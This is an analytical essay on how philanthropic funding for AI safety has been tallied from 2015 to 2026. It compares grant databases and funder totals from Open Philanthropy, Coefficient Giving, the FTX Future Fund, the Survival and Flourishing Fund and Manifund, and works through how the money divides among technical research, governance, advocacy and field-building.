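Splitting budgets has also become harder. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, handles expenses for 26 research groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, but it also works on dangers other than AI. Non-Trivial, which runs a research programme for young people, puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI. It is defensible to count a fifth of such an organisation as AI safety, but hard to say which activities make up that fifth. Brodski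 expects many more such cases as concern about AI spreads into general-purpose charities.

The field also now has the kind of organisation that Farquhar found missing. Brodski thought that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington with 34 employees, probably spends more than $20 million a year. That is an outsider's rough guess, but even half that amount would be more than the entire field spent in 2016.

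## Tallies of public grant records, 2015 to 2024

Most estimates after Farquhar's start from funders' published grants, which cover far more recipients than one person could survey about their budgets. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, for example, can be downloaded as a spreadsheet that lists each grant's title, recipient, topic, date and amount. An analyst selects the AI grants, labels each by activity and adds up the amounts under each label. This takes a few hours for a single funder.

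Filtering by heading leaves out some grants. Most analysts filter by "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but Good Ventures filed its $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Open Philanthropy used that same heading for $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, although it filed another AI safety grant to the university under the AI heading. Removing apparent duplicates can also leave out money. Open Philanthropy made two grants called "GovAI — General Support (November 2024)", one of $600,000 and one of $400,000, and an analyst who deletes repeated titles will drop one of them.

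### Totals by funder

Stephen McAleese's overview, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, covers more funders than any other tally of this period. It combines the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived fund that made grants in 2022. It leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund. An "Other" column holds large single gifts, such as the $15.6 million that an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021.

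By this count, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, roughly 12% of its $2.8 billion in total grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $53 million since 2019, including about $30 million in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $10 million to AI safety, half of its total grants at the time.

McAleese sorted the money by funder, not by activity, so the overview gives no split between research, policy and advocacy. In the overview, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $257,000 but its average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants hold most of the money. Any split is hard to measure because it depends largely on how those few grants are labeled.

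McAleese estimated several other sources separately and left them off the main chart. The largest was company safety teams, at $32 million a year. That estimate doubles salaries to approximate total expenses, based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each started a new programme of about $10 million. These programmes and the company teams came to about $62 million, all for technical work, compared with roughly $80 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A tally of safety funders alone therefore understates the technical share of all money spent on AI safety, though most of the missing money is not philanthropy.

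McAleese also cited two earlier totals. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, a range too wide to say whether the field was growing. The other total is about $40 million for 2019, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

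To reach that $40 million, 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 to smooth out the multi-year ones, so it is not really a figure for 2019. 80,000 Hours also guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and the effective altruism movement, and divided that sum among causes by impression. It describes its figures as extremely rough.

Averaging over the three years was sensible, but the result still depends heavily on two very large grants, $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million for a new think tank in 2019. Counted in full, they average $28 million a year, about 70% of the $40 million.

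### OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant would probably count as technical research in a tally by recipient, but the funder mostly wanted influence. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money paid for.

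It also wrote that most of OpenAI's work was then on advancing the state of the art in AI research. Farquhar had estimated that OpenAI spent a total of $450,000 on safety in 2016. Unless that spending grew very quickly, much of the $10 million a year paid for making AI systems more capable, which fits none of the usual categories.

The second grant created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. The centre was to analyse AI and national security, brief officials and train people for policy jobs. Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency, led it. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also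 worried that the centre might draw attention to AI and lead to premature regulation, which it thought could do harm.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET, a think tank, a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET reported the August grant as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's own record, and its total funding as over $100 million. With an earlier grant of $55 million, the grants in the funder's records add up to $101.9 million. If McAleese's $336 million total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving includes all three grants, about 30% of it went to CSET.

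The table below shows how these grants affect the yearly figures. It excludes the $8 million grant. The right-hand columns spread each grant evenly, starting from the month of its award.

| Millions of dollars | OpenAI, at award | CSET, at award | OpenAI, spread | CSET, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30.0 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
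| 2021 | 0 | 38.9 | 0 | 16.4 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |

Counting grants in the year of award puts all the money with an AI laboratory in 2017, all of it with a think tank in 2019, and none with either in 2018 or 2020. This might suggest that the funder changed its priorities and gave only intermittently. If each grant is spread over its term, both organisations were funded in 2019, with almost equal sums.

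Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2017 totaled about $43 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI, so whichever category contains that grant gets at least 69% of the year's money.

### Open Philanthropy's own labels

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, lists 37 grants that the funder had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It roughly sorts them by how much of each grant supported governance work: more than 90%, between 35% and 90%, or less than 35%. The top band has 22 grants, including CSET's and one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research by Neil Thompson on trends in computing and AI. The bottom band has 11, including general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

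The OpenAI grant is one of four in the middle band, so by the funder's estimate, between $10.5 million and $27 million of it counted as governance. That is 24% to 62% of the year's total AI funding, before adding any other governance grants made in 2017. The funder called its percentages guesses, and said that it chose the cutoffs for convenience and did not officially use them in budgeting.

The list also shows that the number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money given. It has 17 grants from 2020 and only two from 2019, but one of those two is the $55 million for CSET. Open Philanthropy said that its yearly spending on governance varied greatly, depending on how much time its staff had and which opportunities they found. If a single year's split depends on those factors, it is weak evidence of a preference.

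These labels are hard to match to the categories used elsewhere. The funder defined governance work to include both research and "practice and influence" (efforts to get good ideas adopted), so its 90% band can include advocacy. It also counted grants for training and career advice when it thought they would help AI policy. Other estimators would call those grants field-building.

Open Philanthropy also said it was selective about governance grants because of "sign uncertainty", meaning it often could not tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Stricter regulation, for example, might reduce the danger or might push AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In the post's numerical example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Adding a 20% chance of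 100 units of harm reduces the expected benefit to 20 units and doubles the cost to $50,000 per unit. Open Philanthropy had met this problem more often in governance than in its grants for technical alignment research, though it said some technical grants had it too.

Before 2022, Open Philanthropy gave CSET, a policy research center, more than three times as much as it gave OpenAI. Its largest grants therefore don't fit the description of the philanthropy as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues" in Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, published in a scholarly handbook, though the description is fair to the ideas the field grew out of. The funder's caution seems to have affected the kind of governance work it paid for rather than the amount, since the largest sums went to analysis and advice for officials and not to campaigns for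 particular laws.

### Barnes's labels for 2022 to 2024

Thomas Barnes went further than McAleese in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024). Over a few hours, Barnes marked each grant under the AI heading in Open Philanthropy's list as "policy" or "non-policy", then gave the non-policy grants a narrower label, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness, evaluations or field-building. Barnes judged most grants by title alone and warned that there were certainly errors.

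Barnes found $28 million of technical grants in 2024, of which 68%, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks, meaning tests of what AI models can do. Most of that came from one call for proposals on benchmarks. Without evaluations, the technical grants ran as follows:

| | Technical grants excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024, projected | $10.8 million |

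The projection seems to extend ten months of funding to a full year at the same rate. Excluding evaluations from the $28 million leaves about $9 million for ten months, or $10.8 million for twelve. On these numbers, funding for technical safety apart from evaluations fell by 83% in two years. Barnes also objected that most of the remaining money went to work that might pay off later, like training people and measuring models, and little to making systems safe now. The fear was that evaluations would show clearly when dangerous systems had arrived but wouldn't stop anyone from building them.

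A member of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team replied that the $28 million was a modest underestimate, because two months of the year were left and some approved grants were not yet on the funder's website. The reply also defended evaluations, arguing that showing people what models can do may make companies and governments more willing to pay for safeguards. Another commenter noted that the funder paid for a lot of technical training through a separate capacity-building programme, which Barnes's filter left out. The funder later reported $168 million for 2024, six times Barnes's figure, which covers only the technical grants published by October.

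Late publication of grants makes the 2024 end of the comparison less reliable, but it can't explain the fall from 2022 to 2023. Two Open Philanthropy grantmakers said a staff shortage, which has little to do with priorities, had held back technical giving. Ajeya Cotra, who then ran the technical team, wrote in *New roles on my team* in autumn 2023 that it was severely short of staff. Three people who had worked on technical grants had left for other roles in 2021, and Cotra thought the team could readily double its giving with more people. Peter Favaloro, who joined the same work, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held technical funding back too much, but added that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

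### Checking the 2022 grants

Barnes's headline figures cover only the technical side, so a policy total has to be calculated from the grants themselves. Open Philanthropy's list for 2022 has 47 grants under the AI heading, worth $72.3 million. Subtracting Barnes's $62.1 million leaves about $10 million for policy. Sorting the grants again by title gives a similar figure of $11.1 million, or 15% of the total, across eight grants that are plainly about governance or policy. The two largest are $4.8 million for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and $2.7 million for Rethink Priorities, a research group.

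Three rows account for most of the rest of the money. The largest, $14.5 million, covers a set of alignment projects that the funder entered as a single grant. The second is $13.3 million to MIT for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", which continues the Thompson project that Open Philanthropy rated in 2020 as more than 90% governance. The third is $10.7 million to Redwood Research.

Barnes almost certainly counted the MIT grant as technical, because the other 46 grants total $59.0 million, less than the $62.1 million Barnes classed as technical. That is understandable, since the grant's title mentions neither policy nor governance and forecasting was one of Barnes's technical labels. If the grant instead follows the funder's earlier rating, governance rises from 15% of the 2022 money to 34%. Both figures are reasonable because Thompson's group studies how computing and AI are developing, which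 is useful to engineers, economists and governments.

Technical funding still shows the decline that Barnes described if this grant is moved. Without MIT's money, the 2022 figure would be $48.8 million, and the fall to $10.8 million would still be 78%. Moving the grant therefore affects the trend much less than it affects the split among categories.

The funder's own estimate for 2022 is harder to reconcile with the public list. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra used a narrow definition of technical safety and put technical grants that year at around $25 million, less than half of Barnes's figure. Leaving out MIT, Epoch AI and the grants for training programmes and fellowships still leaves about $38 million. Some of the remaining gap may come from grants that staff outside Cotra's team handled, or that Open Philanthropy decided on in one year and dated in another.

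The figures for 2023 also disagree. McAleese found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy for all AI safety that year, while Barnes found $43.4 million for technical work excluding evaluations. If both were right, policy and evaluations together would have received only about $2.6 million, which is hard to believe because governance alone received $11 million the year before. McAleese and Barnes probably used different versions of the list or filtered it differently.

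### The FTX Future Fund

Anyone tallying grants for 2022 also has to decide how to treat the FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February 2022, and by late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. "Regrantors", over a hundred people to whom the fund had given budgets to hand out, awarded $11 million of the AI money. Another $5 million came from an open call for applications, and $5 million was one grant chosen by the fund's staff.

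McAleese estimated that AI safety projects had received about $32 million by August. The biggest grants McAleese named were $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell University. McAleese also listed $490,000 for a course in machine learning safety. None of these grants was for lobbying or campaigning.

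FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. McAleese therefore counted nothing after 1 August, and warned that even the earlier total could be too high if the Future Fund had not paid everything it promised. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy's grantmaking that autumn and spent the first months on emergency grants for projects that the collapse had left short. Where Open Philanthropy replaced a promised Future Fund grant, the same work can appear in both funders' records and be counted twice, although only one of them paid for it.

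Adding the $32 million to Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants would lower the governance share from 15% to about 11%, or from 34% to 23% if the MIT grant is counted as governance. This assumes that almost all of the $32 million went to technical research and training.

### Money missing from the lists

Late publication affects the newest year most, as it did in Barnes's count for 2024, so the last year's total in any tally tends to be too low. Waiting a year or two largely fixes this, but it does not fix other gaps.

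These tallies miss other foundation grants besides the Packard Foundation's. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million for CSET in November 2019, to study how AI affects cybersecurity and how AI systems fail by accident. Private donors' gifts are even harder to count, because the donors need not publish anything. McAleese could include the large cryptocurrency gifts only because their recipients had announced them, but left the largest, $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, off the chart.

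The filter on AI also excludes grants that Open Philanthropy made under a heading for growing the effective altruism community, with an emphasis on the long-term future. These came to about $72 million in 2022, as much as Open Philanthropy gave under the AI heading. Much of this money had nothing to do with AI, but it included $2.0 million for BlueDot Impact and $2.3 million for Should We Studio, a video production company.

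These gaps affect advocacy most. Among the 47 AI grants of 2022, only one title mentions public communication, on a $110,000 grant for an independent journalist (0.15% of the money), and none mentions lobbying or campaigning. The funder may still have paid for advocacy. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in general support in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy described the centre on a later grant page as working on "research, field-building, and advocacy". If a tenth of the 2022 grant went to advocacy, that would be almost five times the journalism grant. By early 2025 a few titles did include the word "advocacy", including those of the Global Shield grant and a $580,236 grant to Good Ancestors Policy, which shared the same broad title.

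Public grant records omit some policy funding. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, explained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. His team regularly recommended such projects to other donors instead. The resulting grants are not in Good Ventures' database, and usually not in anyone else's.

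How much money this involves is disputed. In the same discussion, a critic guessed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, specifically for the governance team as well. The critic then conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance, which was harder for an outsider to see. Both therefore accepted that a tally of Good Ventures' grants may miss a larger part of policy work than of technical research. A share of 15% for governance in 2022 is therefore probably too low, even if every label is right.

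## Grant records and funders' own totals, 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it expected that year's total to pass $1 billion. These figures come from its post on its large grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to September.

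A few very large grants account for much of the growth. Most of the funder's grants above $20 million to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is about a sixth of the expected $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time helping new organisations start, which takes more work per dollar at first. Six months later the funder expected to nearly triple its 2025 total, so a funder's forecast of its own giving can be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars.

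The letter also gives figures for technical safety research alone, $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Subtracting these from the wider totals gives the amounts for the rest of the portfolio.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 46 | 157 | 241% |
| Everything else in the total | 122 | 194 | 59% |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | 109% |

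By these numbers, technical research grew from 27% to 45% of the total in one year. The subtraction relies on the two documents defining technical safety and dating grants in the same way, which is likely but not certain.

The chief executive's explanation was that better AI models had made experimental safety work easier by early 2025, so the main limits were now money and people rather than a lack of useful research approaches. The technical team published a call for proposals and simplified its approval process. The chief executive also described the team as recovering from a slow start, so the shift in the split may be due as much to the team catching up as to any decision to favour technical research over other work.

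The 2024 figure is also 64% higher than the $28 million Barnes counted in the public list that October. Some of the difference is money the funder awarded in the last two months of the year, and some may come from different definitions.

### The public lists for the same years

The funder's website lists grants by fund. In mid-October 2026, Manifund added up the grants for 2025 and counted 189 worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The funder reported $351 million, which is $27 million more than the AI fund's total and $58 million less than the two funds' combined $409.3 million.

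Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, but leaving the fund out would probably omit some AI funding. The funder has previously filed AI field-building grants, such as the one to BlueDot Impact, under a general heading for catastrophic risks.

The grant counts don't match either. The chief executive's letter reports more than 200 technical research grants, but the AI fund's list has only 189 grants for 2025. Those 189 should also include governance and capacity-building grants, since Research Connect gives technical research, governance and capacity building as the fund's purposes. Either the list lacks some technical grants or some rows combine several, as one row did for the $14.5 million of alignment projects in 2022.

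The lists also change after the year has ended, so a year's total depends on when an analyst downloads the records. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for the Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund concluded that the funder sometimes changes a grant's date or category as well as adding new grants.

The gaps are much larger for 2026. By 1 November, Manifund found 75 grants worth $240.6 million in the AI fund and 13 worth $46.3 million in the Opportunities Fund. The lists omitted the $160 million for Resolution, which the funder had announced in July. They also omitted more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all the grants listed for the AI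 fund.

All three missing grants pay for technical research or for bringing people into it, so a split based on the public list would understate the technical share. If a fifth of the listed $240.6 million went to governance, adding the three grants would cut that share to a tenth. In the older records, the grants most likely to be missing were those to politically sensitive groups, so the advocacy share looks too small. For the newest year, late publication of a few huge technical grants has a bigger effect in the opposite direction, but it should disappear once the funder updates its lists.

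Investments may also be hard to classify. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. This is meant to keep their funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy affects. According to the foundation, Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027. Someone compiling a list could reasonably record such a deal as AI funding, a malaria grant, or both.

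### Whether the headline figure includes governance

Coefficient Giving's $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" appears to exclude its governance grants. That description doesn't mention governance, and the September post mentions policy only in passing, in a note welcoming Caleb Watney, a new hire who will lead the funder's AI policy work in Washington.

But other details suggest that the headline figure may include some or all governance grants. The post gives the $68 million renewal for Epoch AI as an example of the growth it describes, and Luke Muehlhauser, the longtime head of the funder's governance work, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. The chief executive's letter also uses "AI safety and security" for a field whose grantees work on "alignment, control, and governance", and the headline figure may use "security" in the same broad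 sense.

The public lists don't show whether the headline total includes governance. If it doesn't, and if the lists are complete and contain only AI grants, governance received the $58 million difference, or 14% of the combined $409.3 million. If it does, the $58 million could be non-AI grants in the Opportunities Fund. In either case, any grants missing from the lists would change the sum.

The share for technical research depends on which total is used, since its $157 million is 45% of the $351 million but only 38% of the $409.3 million. Much of the remainder paid for field-building, so governance and advocacy did not necessarily receive more than half the money.

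### Three policy grants out of 158

Governance grants can also be counted one at a time, but this is easy to get wrong. In 2026 a writer who wanted donors to support lobbying instead of research compared industry's lobbying budgets with those of safety groups. The writer also searched the AI fund's 2025 list, which then had 158 grants, and found three policy grants: one to RAND (a large American research institute), one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and one to Training for Good for a policy fellowship.

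A commenter replied that there were more grants, and named five worth over $1 million each, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The writer agreed that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but said they had mainly been looking for grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without limit. The search had found only one notable example, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

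Neither of them mentioned SeedAI, which received $1,610,178 in March 2025. Longterm Wiki's *SeedAI — General Support* reproduces the funder's description, which mentions the group's work on "policy approaches to AI testing and evaluation". The word the writer was looking for is in the description but not in the title or the recipient's name.

Adding the six missed grants raises the count from three to nine. They total at least $9.9 million: $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $2.3 million for Global Shield, $1.6 million for SeedAI, and more than $1 million each for the other three. That is nearly as much as the $11.5 million Longterm Wiki lists for one grant the search found, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

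Keyword searches can also produce false hits. Most estimators would count a policy fellowship as field-building because it is a training programme. Tarbell trains and supports journalists, so the commenter's longer list mixes governance research with public communication. The list has since grown from 158 grants to 189.

Even on the corrected list, governance is not a large part of the funder's giving. Leaving out the grants to RAND and Training for Good, the known policy and journalism grants total at least $21 million, about 5% of the $409.3 million in the two lists. The true share is higher, because there are surely grants that nobody in the discussion named. If the $58 million calculated above is about right, the commenter's method still misses more than half of the money.

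### The other funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the widest current survey of what AI safety funders give. Where Manifund can separate a funder's AI safety grants from its other grants, it counts only the AI safety grants. The table below gives the figures in millions of dollars and the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
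|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff member's post; covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations, main round only |
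| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from giving up to November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | about 10 | Manifund's estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from giving up to November |
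| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in its predecessor |

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research. Its 2025 figure is the announced budget for 27 AI safety projects. The GTR AI Safety Fund started in September 2026, when the German technology investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year.

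The 2025 column is more reliable than the 2026 one, though not completely. Manifund estimated the figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and took Longview's from a staff member's post. Longview separately reported that it directed more than $75 million in 2025 across all its causes. BlueDot's zero is rounded down from $9,516.

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so total giving would more than triple if the forecasts hold. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 54%, but the size of that fall depends on uncertain figures. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has described and Longview gives the same amount as in 2025, the 2026 total drops to about $1.59 billion and Coefficient Giving's share is 63%, a fall half as large.

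Manifund does not divide the money by activity, and for some funders outsiders could not do so either. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Lightcone Commons and the Tactical Opportunities Fund account for $435 million of the 2026 column, almost a quarter of it, and by November none of them had published a full list of grants with amounts. Anyone who leaves these funders out of an estimate is assuming that they divide their money the same way as the others. That is unlikely for the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants also cover defences against biological and cyber attacks.

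Manifund also leaves some funders out of the table, which affects advocacy in particular. The Future of Life Institute's eight grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, more than Manifund gave that year, but the institute appears only in a list of funders not included. Its $1 million grant to HITRECORD, a media company, is 14% of that total. Coefficient Giving's share for public communication appears to be far lower, judging by the titles in its lists. The institute does not publish the size of its grants to people who make content about AI.

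### Manifund's Trace database

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database of grants that anyone can search or download. According to *Announcing Trace*, it started with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, over 4,500 grants, over 700 funders and over 1,800 recipients. Manifund built it because recurring questions, such as how much an organisation had raised and when, took too long to answer. It judged that existing collections, including Longterm Wiki and the Donations List Website, were not comprehensive enough.

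Trace collects records from more than twenty sources. They include the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds and Schmidt Sciences, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, announcements by recipients, and Jaan Tallinn's own list of donations. Trace also uses Form 990, the annual tax return that most US nonprofits must file and make public. Automated programs regularly update the records from most of these sources.

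Drawing on so many sources fills gaps in any one funder's list, but it also means that the same gift can be recorded several times. A donation from Tallinn might appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, in Tallinn's own list and in the recipient's announcement, possibly with different dates or amounts. Someone has to recognise these as the same gift before adding up the total.

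By 1 November, Trace had grown to more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion. The total had risen by 25%, but the number of grants by only about 9%. If all of the increase came from the additional 400 or so grants, they averaged about $1.75 million each, compared with roughly $620,000 for the original ones. Large commitments made in 2026 could explain the difference, as could revised estimates. At launch, the earliest record in the database was from 2003. By November, Manifund described its dated grants as going back to 2007, so it had apparently corrected some of the older entries.

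Trace also breaks funding down by cause area, using the mostly AI-assigned tags that Manifund warns about. Neither a person nor an AI can tell much about a grant's cause area from a short title and the words "general support". Errors on large grants matter much more. The $160 million for Resolution equals 4.6% of Trace's $3.5 billion, so one wrong tag on a grant of that size would move a category by more than four percentage points.

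For funders that publish nothing, Trace includes lump sums labelled as estimates. Manifund says it does this in the spirit of the essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. For example, Trace puts the Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $15.0 million in 2025, $25.0 million in 2026 and $47 million altogether, but has itemised only 9% of that total, about $4 million. The fund says it has made more than 150 grants, while Trace has 49 records for it. The Bulletin, which Manifund also publishes, puts the fund's 2026 giving at $40 million, based on private communications.

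Lump sums help in estimating total funding, but they distort a split by activity because one tag covers dozens of unknown grants. Anyone calculating percentages from Trace would do better to leave out the lump sums and report them separately. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, this would exclude 91% of the money.

Even perfect cause tags would not show funders how money divides between research and advocacy. A cause is the problem a grant is meant to address, such as AI risk or pandemics, while an activity is what the grant pays people to do. A laboratory and a protest group can work on the same cause, so their grants could carry the same tag.

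### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants by cause

An outside analyst used the websites of 89 organisations recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round to assign each to one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years. The minimum funding estimate for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly or only on it. The maximum added the full grant of every organisation for which it was one of two causes. The best guess was the midpoint.

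| Cause | Minimum | Midpoint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $29.4 million | $30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.16 million | $0.29 million |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.1 million | $2.9 million |

Taking the midpoint splits every two-cause grant in half. This would be a poor rule for a large mixed grant, but it makes little difference here because only about $2.5 million of the $34.2 million went to organisations with two causes. AI's share is between 82% and 89%, however those grants are divided. The minimum for biosecurity is the sum of two grants, $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio.

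The analyst did not claim to know most of the organisations well, but would have been extremely surprised if corrections changed any cause's figure by more than a few percent. The analyst had the impression that earlier rounds had spread their money more widely, with more going to reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example. AI was already the largest cause then, but was less dominant.

### The same grants by activity

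The method gives much wider ranges when applied to activities. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list, the twelve largest recipients working on AI received $13.8 million in total, almost half of the AI money. The labels below are judgements about each organisation's one or two main activities in 2025.

| Recipient | Recommended | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Governance research, advocacy |
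| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | Governance research, advocacy |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | Governance research, advocacy |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | Field-building |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | Technical research, advocacy |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Governance research |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | Technical research, field-building |
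| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Technical research, field-building |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Advocacy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | Governance research, advocacy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | Advocacy |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Governance research, field-building |

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress and writes up its forecasts as scenarios for a wide readership. The AI Policy Institute runs opinion polls on AI and uses the results to press for regulation. Palisade Research tests what AI systems can do and tries to bring the results to the attention of politicians and the public. PIBBSS runs research fellowships, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue. Tarbell counts as advocacy here only because public communication falls under that heading.

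| Activity | Minimum | Midpoint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Governance research | 7% | 32% | 57% |
| Advocacy | 11% | 37% | 64% |
| Field-building | 10% | 19% | 29% |

Mixed organisations received 72% of the money, which is why the ranges are so wide. Advocacy could have received between a ninth and almost two thirds of the total. Most of the grants are for general support, so the list does not help narrow the ranges.

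Farquhar classed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a mathematics group, but by 2025 it worked mainly on public communication and research on international agreements. An estimator who still classed it as technical would raise the midpoint for technical research from 11% to 23%.

Technical research got at most 22% of the money in these twelve grants, compared with at least 38% of Coefficient Giving's money in the same year. This suggests that the two funders differ, but it probably overstates the gap, because many of the fund's smaller grants went to technical work, including $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and $548,000 for METR.

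The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. They made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended. Among the twelve, pledges covered $1,392,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000, $719,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, and $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000. The Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute had no matching pledges.

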